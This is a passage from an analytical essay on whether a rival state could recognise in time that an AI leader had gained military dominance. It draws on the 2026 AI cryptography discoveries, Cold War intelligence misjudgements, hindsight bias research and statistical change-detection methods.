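On decentralisation, he counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites. Suppose a breakthrough is equally likely at each of 12 laboratories, and B can watch four of them closely, with a 90% chance of noticing a breakthrough at any one of the four. B's chance of noticing the breakthrough is then only 30%. In practice, a few companies own most of the computing power, so their laboratories are more likely to succeed. If there is a 75% chance that the breakthrough happens at one of the four B watches, B's chance of noticing it rises to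 about 68%. Decentralisation will be a bigger problem if frontier research comes to need fewer chips.

Spying would help a rival see A's progress, but A cannot easily tell whether an intruder wants to monitor that progress or steal its models. At present, an intruder might well succeed. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that puts both companies at or just below level three on the five-level security scale. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that this leaves them vulnerable to espionage by capable states. Weak security does have one advantage, because a rival that can see inside A's laboratories is less likely to attack them by mistake. When A improves its security to prevent theft, it also makes its progress harder for the rival to see.

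In the Modern War Institute essay, Iskander Rehman doubts that even good intelligence-gathering would identify the decisive moment. AI produces nothing like the radioactive debris that reveals a nuclear test. Rehman expects neither side to know exactly when superintelligence has arrived or when AI has properly begun to improve itself. He thinks people will accept only gradually that it has happened, especially if the system doesn't resemble their idea of intelligence. The leader may be unsure too, since even METR's researchers, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate the company's speed-up.

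Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that states will spy on each other's AI projects anyway, because that is the job of intelligence agencies, and that a frightened state might attack even if nobody had proposed a doctrine of sabotage. They also say that most projections put months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to respond. They think MAIM would improve visibility by encouraging states to agree on inspections and other verification.

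This is a good answer to anyone who blames MAIM for creating the problem, but a weaker one to Arnold, whose main claim is that MAIM depends on solving it. Poor visibility is worse for some policies than for others. A false alarm costs B money if it relies on dispersing its missiles and protecting its networks, but could start a war if it relies on sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reduce this difference by proposing that states begin with mild measures and escalate step by step, so that B would not need to be certain before its first move, though it would still need to be fairly certain before its last.

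The point about time is more persuasive, because the evidence from Anthropic fits an acceleration over months or years better than one over weeks. But B can't respond until it recognises the acceleration, which may be long after it begins. Verification could shorten that delay, but it would have to be in place beforehand, and a leader who expects to win has little reason to agree to it.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

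In late 2026 the public learned that American AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Intelligence services already collect encrypted messages that they hope to read later, so a state that learned to break the encryption might be able to read years of a rival's secrets.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which governments adopted to resist future quantum computers, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly reported the findings to the US government, but they restricted access to them and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

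VandeHei reports that the companies and the administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it, and it is unclear whether they all complied. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, which would let small, defined teams continue the research in close coordination with the agency.

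In the joint statement, the companies didn't mention a pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI had nevertheless imposed its own limits. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff not to ask the company's models about cryptography, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The company moved its cryptography work to a need-to-know basis.

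A foreign government that relied on public information would have seen a confusing series of clues.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | What a careful foreign reader could infer |
|---|---|---|
| June | A US order to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption | Probably routine preparation for quantum computers |
| 28 July | Anthropic's improved attacks on two algorithms, with no effect on systems in use | AI can do original codebreaking research |
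| October | More than 300 mathematical results from an unreleased OpenAI model | American companies have much stronger models than they sell |
| 24–29 November | Rumours that a laboratory had broken RSA, a widely used form of encryption | Something important may exist, but its nature is unclear |
| 30 November | Anthropic's papers on the mathematics behind post-quantum encryption | The rumours were probably exaggerated |
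| 2–3 December | American and British officials confirm a different discovery | Some encryption now in use has a real weakness |
| 5 December | The companies' joint statement | At least two companies found weaknesses independently |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the July results, which were one of the clearest early signs. They concerned HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and a weakened version of AES, a standard encryption method. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that the October release already worried leading cryptographers. A government could have concluded by then that AI might soon threaten encryption, but it had no public evidence that this had already happened.

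The rumours began in earnest on 24 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he had heard many claims about a fast method of factoring large numbers, which would undermine RSA encryption. He soon said he could not confirm them. By 27 November the story had reached Hong Kong, where unwire.hk's *OpenAI、Anthropic 傳突破 RSA 加密技術 全球網絡安全或受威脅 新模型延遲推出惹猜測* (2026) also reported speculation that OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying new models because of the supposed breakthrough. OpenAI had said it was delaying its model because it needed more evidence that the model was safe.

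Observers then looked for meaning in small details. Organisers of a cryptography workshop at MIT renamed a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion", according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. Elon Musk wrote that several people had told him about a break of RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into the claims.

Anthropic's papers, published on 30 November, didn't concern RSA and had no practical effect on current systems. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* describes widespread relief. A government relying only on public evidence might have ended its alert on 1 December, a day before the United States confirmed another discovery. The public rumours that the companies had something important were correct, but people trying to explain them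 had settled on the wrong papers.

### What officials revealed

The official statements left much unclear. On 2 December, three American bodies, including the NSA, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately called the discoveries and potential advances in quantum computing a "significant threat", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. Both descriptions can be true if an attack is possible in principle but very expensive.

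The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He would not identify the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) adds that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. An ally could therefore know privately what other governments were still trying to work out from blog posts.

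Some outsiders got further by studying the official advice. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the list of algorithms the NSA had told operators to remove that the secret might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves, another common basis for encryption. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", though he warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

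A foreign government that knew which elliptic curve a rival had broken, but not how much faster the new attack was, could not tell whether its secrets were already exposed or safe for the foreseeable future. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if a new method took 2^100 steps, but a machine doing 10^18 steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish. If the method took 2^80 steps, the same machine would need two weeks.

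### What a foreign government could have known

From public sources alone, a foreign government could not have been confident that the discovery existed until 2 December. The secret held for about ten weeks if the companies first told the American government at the very end of the summer, or about five months if they told it in June or July. That is a large part of a seven- or eight-month lead. Because the companies are not revealing when they made their discoveries, a rival can't work out how long the secret held, even in hindsight.

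A government with good spies might have known much earlier. A description of a mathematical attack may fit on a few pages, so it is easier to steal than a leading model, which is an enormous file. A government might also have learned of the weakness from its own researchers. Two American companies found weaknesses separately, so a Chinese laboratory some months behind them could plausibly do the same. It would then know something about its rival's abilities without having seen the rival's work.

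The case probably makes such secrets look easier to discover than they usually would be. The United States had to warn companies and agencies because its own systems rely on the same encryption, and those warnings gave foreign analysts their best evidence. A new way of finding B's submarines would not expose A to the same danger, so A would have no defensive reason to tell anyone about it.

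## Why were earlier shifts in military power recognised late or wrongly?

Governments have faced state B's problem before, with weapons they understood much better than anyone understands AI. In the late 1940s, American analysts predicted the first Soviet atomic bomb almost four years too late. A decade later, analysts feared a large Soviet missile lead that didn't exist. In 1990, military planners expected thousands of American deaths in the Gulf War, but 148 Americans died in combat. Governments overestimated rivals in some of these cases and underestimated them in others, so assuming the worst would not have prevented every error.

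### The Soviet atomic bomb

After the United States bombed Hiroshima in 1945, American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb ranged from two years to never, as Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?* In October 1946, the CIA first estimated that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, its analysts considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb. Steury observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) that three years of analysis had made the estimates more precise but less accurate.

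The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet Union's uranium supply. The Soviet Union was mining poorer but usable deposits in the Urals, though pre-war geological surveys had suggested that it had little ore of its own, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's high-grade ore. The CIA had indirect evidence of the Soviet supply. A source reported that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was sending 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only three to five tons of calcium a year, and the only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was in making uranium metal.

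In June 1947, the analysts wrote that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they concluded that the programme could not be going well because the known ore reserves were too small to support it. They trusted an old estimate of the reserves and used it to dismiss new evidence that the estimate was wrong. An analyst would make the same mistake today by refusing to believe a Chinese model's test scores because its developer was thought to have too few chips.

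Access to secret information didn't prevent misjudgements. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime American bomb project, told the Senate in November 1945 that a secret Soviet project would probably take 15 to 20 years. He knew how hard it had been to build the American factories, and that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted a Soviet bomb by around 1951, much closer to the actual date of 1949, but the historian Michael Gordin doesn't think they reasoned much better. The shortages Groves expected did slow the Soviet project, but he underestimated how much else Stalin would sacrifice for it.

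Forecasters also meant different things by "having the bomb". Some meant knowing how to make one, while others meant a first test or a usable stockpile. People could therefore agree on "five years" for different reasons, and some were still giving that estimate several years later. A forecast that AI will give a state dominance in five years has the same weakness unless the forecaster says what would count as dominance.

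Even the Soviet government couldn't predict the date of its first atomic test. The test came 20 months after the target set in 1946, according to Holloway in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. An American spy who had read the official plan would have wrongly predicted a test around the end of 1947. The CIA did hear about the delay, and its July 1948 memo, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, mentions that the lack of progress had seriously disturbed the Soviet leadership. This was probably true, but a project well behind its own schedule can still finish much earlier than its rival expects.

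The delay may have helped the Americans detect the test. Burr (2009) reports that the Air Force's detection network was not operating routinely until the spring of 1949, so it might have missed a test held on the original schedule. The network's first 111 alerts had natural causes, such as earthquakes. The 112th came on 3 September, when a weather aircraft returned with radioactive dust on its filters. Scientists spent nearly three weeks confirming what it was. On 20 September, CIA analysts issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. President Truman announced the test three days later.

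The CIA's director told Congress that the agency had not been taken by surprise because it was wrong by only a few months, but he was counting from the earliest date it had forecast instead of the most probable one. The Soviet Union surprised American intelligence again in August 1953, when it tested a thermonuclear weapon nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Holloway calls that weapon an intermediate type and dates the first true Soviet "superbomb" to November 1955, so historians still have to decide which test ended the American lead.

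### A nuclear monopoly that gave little control

Everyone knew in August 1945 that the United States had the atomic bomb, but people misjudged how much it could achieve with it. American negotiators hoped the bomb would make Stalin more willing to compromise. Stalin feared that pressure and became deliberately stubborn to avoid looking weak, as Holloway shows from a meeting of foreign ministers in London that September. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a warning, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs at the time, by the historian David Rosenberg's count.

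American planners became less confident in their atomic monopoly as they studied the details. In May 1949, almost four years after Hiroshima and three months before the monopoly ended, a committee appointed by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. War plans assumed that Soviet forces would still overrun Western Europe and that the Allies would have to fight their way back, as in 1944.

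"A Wasting Asset" (Trachtenberg, 1988) shows that many American officials knew their nuclear advantage was temporary and worried about what would happen when it ran out. Some wanted to use it while it lasted. A shorter essay, "Making Grand Strategy" (Trachtenberg, 1999), describes NSC-68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950 whose drafters wanted enough military power to push the Soviet Union back without fighting. Building up the forces took two years, and by then Truman was about to leave office. By the end of 1954, the Eisenhower administration had settled for defending what the West already held.

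Holloway thinks the advantage gave the United States the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, and made the Soviet Union more cautious about war even as it became less willing to compromise. Whether nuclear superiority can do more than that is still disputed. Advocates of superiority point to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the 1999 Kargil crisis between India and Pakistan. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) rejects that reading and argues that weapons suited to preventing a catastrophe are not necessarily suited to extracting concessions.

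If A gained a similar advantage through AI, B might recognise it immediately and still overestimate what A could do with it. But 50 bombs on slow aircraft were a weak means of controlling a country as large as the Soviet Union. The case is good evidence that a monopoly on a powerful weapon need not bring dominance, but it is much less informative about a leader that could use its new weapons in large numbers from the start.

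### The missile gap

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. They became less alarmed over the next two years, and in February 1960 they forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. That forecast, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *National Intelligence Estimate*, records that Air Force intelligence expected the total to be near the top of the range. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

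In September 1961, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review, says even this was somewhat too high. The forecast had been at least six times too large, and perhaps more than twenty times.

The agencies had followed Soviet missile tests closely and knew that the rocket worked, but they knew very little about how many the Soviet Union was making or where it was putting them. In a draft briefing from February 1961, Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the CIA's estimates, admitted that he would have preferred to give no numbers, but the missile was too important for that. So the analysts estimated what Soviet industry could build and assumed that Soviet leaders would want to build it. But those leaders had probably decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of the first, cumbersome missiles and wait for a better one. B could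 make the same mistake if it saw an excellent model in A's laboratories and assumed that A's armed forces were already using it.

Evidence against the gap made little difference at first. In April 1960, a group of intelligence officers reported that they could find only one operational launch site, but the agencies reasoned that a lack of evidence for other sites didn't prove there were none. This was sensible while they could observe so little of the country, but it meant that failed searches couldn't change their minds until they could search much more thoroughly. Photographs from the first spy satellites made that possible. By September 1961, the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where missiles were most likely to be.

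The Air Force still disagreed. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961) includes its dissent, which put the number at about 50, partly because of the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy. But Soviet leaders had been deliberately exaggerating their strength, and their confident behaviour was part of the bluff.

The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in mid-1961, when analysts had expected the Soviets to have their best chance to gain an advantage. That September, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen examined whether a small surprise attack could destroy the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. Kaysen thought it might largely succeed, but it could still have led to millions of American deaths, and Kennedy never ordered it. In less than a year, American officials had gone from fearing that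 the United States was vulnerable to asking whether the Soviet Union was, mainly because they had better information.

### The 1991 Gulf War

In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the United States assembled a coalition to drive it out. The coalition was clearly stronger, and analysts had years of experience with both sides' tanks and aircraft, but most of them still badly misjudged how one-sided the war would be.

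| Forecaster | Forecast of American losses |
|---|---|
| Officials quoted in the press, September 1990 | 20,000 to 30,000 dead and wounded |
| Barry Posen, political scientist, November | 4,000 to 10,000 dead and wounded, with 1,000 dead in the lower case |
| Joshua Epstein, military analyst, December | 3,000 to 16,000 dead and wounded, including 1,049 to 4,136 dead |
| Military medical planners, December | 20,000 dead and wounded, including 7,000 dead |
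| John Mearsheimer, political scientist, January 1991 | Fewer than 1,000 dead |

The earliest official estimates for the 1991 Gulf War probably assumed a frontal attack with a smaller force than the coalition eventually used. But medical planners still expected 7,000 deaths after the plan had changed, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016). *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert* reports that the US Third Army forecast a six-month war. The ground war took about 100 hours. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) puts the coalition's deaths at 240, including 148 Americans, out of 795,000 troops.

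Mearsheimer came closest by judging the quality of the two armies instead of running a combat model. But a reader in January 1991 could not reliably tell which forecaster to believe.

Many people concluded after the 1991 Gulf War that advanced technology had won it. Biddle argues that the technology was so effective only because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes and coalition troops were skilled enough to exploit them. His main evidence is a set of computer simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which an American armoured regiment destroyed an Iraqi brigade in a sandstorm. The Iraqis had left their tanks behind loose piles of sand instead of digging them into the ground, and their observation posts had failed to warn of the attack. The Americans could see through the storm with thermal sights. American control of the air had also led many Iraqi crews to leave their tanks, which were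 the main targets of air attacks.

| Simulated conditions | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As in the real battle | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get warning but are badly dug in | about 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and get warning | almost 50 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes, but Americans lack thermal sights | 16 |
| Iraqis badly dug in but get warning, and Americans lack thermal sights | 39 |
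| Both Iraqi mistakes, but Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air | 40 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes, but Americans arrive in a strung-out formation | more than 25 |

If the Iraqis had corrected either mistake alone, the Americans would have lost at most three more vehicles. If they had corrected both, the Americans would have lost nearly 50, over 70% of their force. The value of the thermal sights also depended on which mistakes the Iraqis made. Without the sights, the Americans would have lost 14 more vehicles against a defender making both mistakes and about 37 more against one that was badly dug in but had warning. Biddle calls this a nonlinear interaction, meaning that the effect of one advantage depends on which others are present. Scoring technology and skill separately and adding up the scores would have missed it.

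State A could therefore gain a crushing advantage from a technology that B had already seen, because B was making mistakes that A could now use the technology to exploit. B might correct one of them, see no benefit and wrongly conclude that it was helpless. The simulations cover only one battle, and Biddle acknowledges that they can't replace observation of real events. But they offer an explanation of why neither side's list of weapons showed the size of the gap before the fighting.

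Opinion about the balance of power changed within days. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter the coalition, yet its president, Saddam Hussein, remained in power for another 12 years.

### Nuclear primacy in 2006

In 2006, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. Russia's arsenal had shrunk and aged since the Cold War, while American missiles had become more accurate. In their computer model, a surprise attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile.

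The claim caused alarm in Russia. Peter Flory, a Pentagon official, replied that the United States was not seeking such a capability. Other critics doubted that any president could rely on the model, for much the same reasons Fearon gives for doubting an AI-assisted strike.

Later events haven't settled whether the United States ever had primacy over Russia. Russia has since modernised its forces, and its invasions of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 give little sign that it felt dominated. The United States may never have had primacy, or it may have had it for a few years but been able to do little with it. Whether a state became dominant can therefore remain uncertain even in hindsight if nobody tests it by starting a war.

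A rival may also see the balance of power quite differently from the side that is ahead. In the later Cold War, Soviet leaders feared that American progress in missile accuracy, submarine tracking and attacks on command systems might give the United States a meaningful advantage. Brendan Green and Austin Long documented this fear in "The MAD Who Wasn't There" (2017), using Soviet bloc records and interviews with former Soviet officials. Western scholars often describe the same period as a stable stalemate in which neither side could disarm the other. The Soviet fear doesn't prove that the danger was real, since military planners have reason to expect the worst. But a rival could believe that the side ahead in AI was close to dominance when that side's own experts thought it impossible.

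### Why surprises look obvious afterwards

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. In one experiment, participants read a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Fischhoff told each of four groups that a different outcome had occurred, and told a fifth group nothing about how the war had ended. All five groups then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been, given the facts in the account.

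| Outcome | Average probability without being told an outcome | Average probability after being told this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

At most one of these outcomes can have been true, but each group rated the outcome it had been given as more likely than the uninformed group did. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they still could not fully ignore it. With Ruth Beyth, he asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Afterwards, when students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they really had.

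Later research confirms the effect. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. In 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 participants and found a somewhat larger effect.

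Hindsight bias distorts how governments learn from surprises. If officials believe a missed warning was obvious, they will blame the analysts who missed it, and those analysts' successors may then raise the alarm too readily. This may have contributed to the mistaken belief in a missile gap, since the CIA's review lists the shock of Sputnik among the influences on its estimates.

### Signals, noise and the cost of believing a warning

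The historian Roberta Wohlstetter described a similar problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Before Japan attacked the American fleet in December 1941, the United States could read Japan's diplomatic messages. In September its codebreakers intercepted a request from Tokyo for the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor. But Tokyo was also asking about other ports, and much of the evidence pointed to an attack in South-East Asia. Wohlstetter called the evidence of the real attack "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence "noise". Historians knew which messages to look for because the attack had already happened, but each message had several reasonable explanations when it was intercepted.

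Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, two American officers received warnings and interpreted them to fit what they already expected. On 27 November, Washington sent its Pacific commanders a war warning. The army commander in Hawaii took it as a reason to guard against sabotage and parked his aircraft close together, which made them easier to destroy from the air. On the morning of the attack, radar operators saw the Japanese aircraft approaching, but the officer who took their report assumed they were American bombers due from California.

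In "Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable" (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the leaders who receive intelligence cause such failures more often than the people who collect it. Leaders have to weigh an uncertain warning against the drawbacks of acting on it, and they have usually heard similar warnings before. In May 1973, Israel partly mobilised because Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, but no attack came. When Egypt made similar preparations that October, Israeli intelligence thought they were probably an exercise, and Israel mobilised too late to meet the attack at full strength.

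Betts was sceptical of the usual remedies. Telling analysts to assume the worst produces more false alarms, which are expensive and make leaders less likely to believe the next warning. Appointing someone to argue against the majority can help at first, but leaders soon discount objections they know are routine. State B's leaders would likewise start to discount warnings if their intelligence service reported every few months that A was on the verge of a breakthrough.

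### Unknowable, or only obvious later?

Hindsight bias supports the claim that a crossing looks more obvious afterwards, but not the sceptic's much stronger claim that it is unknowable at the time. B therefore has a reason to distrust historians who say that the signs were clear, but not a reason to conclude that there were no useful signs.

The best way to tell the two apart is to read what people wrote before they knew the outcome. In 1947, CIA analysts recorded the calculation about Bitterfeld calcium and their reason for rejecting it. Better analysis of the evidence they had would have brought the forecast closer to the truth, though probably not to the right month. In the May 1949 study of an attack on 70 cities, American officers correctly identified the limits of their country's nuclear monopoly while it still existed.

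The number of Soviet missiles in 1960 was closer to unknowable. American analysts couldn't see most of the places where missiles might be, and Kent's note shows that they were aware of how little they knew. They could not have given the right number with confidence, but they could have reported a range wide enough to include it. The outcome of the Gulf War falls in between. One expert's forecast before the fighting began was close to the result, but among many competing forecasts one may be close by chance.

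These cases suggest that governments often have useful evidence of a shift in power but cannot agree in time on what it means. They give little support to the idea that such shifts are always invisible until they are over. Early evidence would help B little if it needed agreement before it could act, but would help more if it could take some precautions while its experts were still arguing.

### Will there be a fire alarm for AI?

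Yudkowsky argued in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017) that experts would never reach such agreement about AI in advance. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they were with two actors who ignored it. People were unsure what the smoke meant and looked to the others for guidance.

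In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no such signal for general AI. He thought each new system would have obvious failings, and respected experts would keep saying that general AI was decades away. Even experts working on a technology can misjudge how close it is. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction was only a remote possibility, and three years later he ran the first one.

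Katja Grace argued in "Beyond Fire Alarms" (2021) that people often act on ambiguous dangers without a clear signal, and that evidence can persuade them gradually. Nuclear weapons are a partial example. Holloway writes that by the mid-1950s the leaders of the nuclear powers understood that nuclear war was unacceptable, and knew that the others understood it too. But they reached this understanding only after ten years, a series of terrifying hydrogen bomb tests and a summit in Geneva.

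Events in 2025 mostly fit Yudkowsky's prediction. Investors panicked within a week of DeepSeek's R1 release in January, but two weeks later the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within about three years, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would take decades to transform the economy. In October, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined thousands of others in calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, but no ban followed.

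Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration was about as clear an alarm as a company could be expected to raise. But outsiders could see little of the evidence behind it, so another government could reasonably take it as a serious warning, a sign of ordinary progress or a message to investors.

Governments reacted more decisively to narrower dangers, such as the weaknesses that AI companies found in encryption. Officials could identify the harm, and they had agencies responsible for dealing with it. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger for general AI than for particular abilities, some of which could affect the military balance more than the arrival of general AI.

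The argument also applies less directly to a rival state than to the public. B's head of government can order precautions in secret without waiting for the world's experts to agree. But the ministers and generals who advise them may also watch one another for signs of alarm, and each has reason to fear being the one to call for an expensive response to a threat that proves not to exist.

### What these cases cannot show

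Historians study these cases because people got them wrong, so the cases can't show how often governments get such judgements right. Gordin notes that the United States announced China's first nuclear test a few weeks before it took place in 1964. The CIA claims in its review that, after 1961, American intelligence could keep an accurate and up-to-date count of Soviet missile launchers. Such successes attract much less attention. The cases also come mostly from American records, because the United States has declassified more than its rivals.

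None of these earlier shifts gave a state strategic dominance over a nuclear-armed rival, so they can't show what gaining such dominance looks like or whether the rival would notice in time. They also can't rule it out, since the nuclear age has lasted only about 80 years and nobody has yet fought a war with AI far better than an opponent's.

AI is in some ways a harder case than any of these. American analysts in the 1940s knew how an atomic bomb worked, but nobody knows what AI system, if any, would be enough for dominance. The Modern War Institute essay points out that the bomb's effect was immediate and visible to everyone, while a very powerful AI might take years to spread through an economy and armed forces. That delay could give B more time, but B would have no single event like Hiroshima to settle whether power had shifted.

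In other ways, AI is easier to follow than Soviet weapons were. Companies sell many of their models, so outsiders can test them, whereas the CIA had no agents in the Soviet Union and nothing to test. B could discover its mistakes much faster than American analysts did. It would need to, because A's lead in the example is only eight months, while the mistaken forecast of the Soviet bomb lasted almost three years and belief in the missile gap almost four.

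## How much warning is enough?

State B has enough warning if it can finish responding before a response stops working. It must detect that something has changed, confirm what it is, decide what to do and then do it. These four stages form a warning budget:

*time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to act < time from the start of the change until a response no longer works*

The same amount of warning may be enough for one response and not for another. Ten months is plenty of time for a government to order its submarines to sea, but not to build more of them.

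### Filling in the budget

Earlier cases suggest how long some of the stages take.

| Stage | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | An American aircraft picks up debris from the first Soviet atomic test | 5 days |
| Confirm | Scientists establish what the debris is | Nearly 3 weeks |
| Confirm | METR estimates Anthropic's speed-up, with access to internal data | 11 weeks |
| Act | A state disperses its launchers and sends more submarines to sea | Days or weeks |
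| Act | The United States makes modest changes to existing warheads | About 10 years |
| Act | The United States builds its first Columbia-class submarine | 11 years (2020 to 2031) |

The figures for warheads and submarines come from Generous and colleagues. Governments take no typical amount of time to decide, since they may need only hours in a crisis but argue for years about a slow trend.

Suppose A secretly speeds up its AI research, and after 12 months B will no longer be able to respond. If B needs six months to notice, 11 weeks to confirm and one month to decide, it has about two and a half months left to act. That is enough time to disperse its launchers but not to build new ones. If B needs new submarines, it has to start building them long before it sees any sign of danger.

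Generous and colleagues describe defence planning as relying on two clocks. One measures how fast a state develops its own defences, and the other how fast science creates new options for its adversaries. The clocks have run at roughly the same speed, but the researchers expect AI to change that.

B can save time by overlapping the stages, for example by dispersing launchers while its analysts are still confirming the evidence. It would then act on weaker evidence and respond to more false alarms.

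### The price of a faster alarm

A branch of statistics called quickest change detection deals with the first stage. An observer receives noisy measurements whose pattern changes at an unknown time, and tries to detect the change quickly without raising too many false alarms. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces the problem to industrial quality control. Early inspectors raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside set limits, which made them slow to notice small changes. The statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence over time instead.

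Suppose B follows one monthly indicator of A's progress and wants to know whether the indicator's average has risen by one standard deviation, the typical size of its random ups and downs. In Page's method, B keeps a running total. Each month it adds the number of standard deviations by which the indicator exceeds its normal average, then subtracts a half. If the total falls below zero, B resets it to zero. In normal times the total tends to drift down, but after a real rise it gains about half a point a month. If B raises the alarm when the total passes 3, it will have a false alarm about once every ten years and notice a real rise after about six months on average.

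In 1971, Gary Lorden proved that Page's method is close to the best possible when false alarms are very rare, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains. The average delay is then roughly:

*ln(average time between false alarms) ÷ information in each observation*

Information here means how strongly a typical observation after the change favours "something has changed" over "nothing has changed". *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, explains the formula in these terms. Each observation supplies evidence, and an observer who wants fewer false alarms must collect more of it before raising an alarm. For a normally distributed indicator that shifts by *μ* standard deviations, the information is *μ*²/2.

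| Size of shift | Average time between false alarms | Delay by the rough formula | Delay by a closer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 10 years | 38 months | 16 months |
| One standard deviation | 10 years | 10 months | 6 months |
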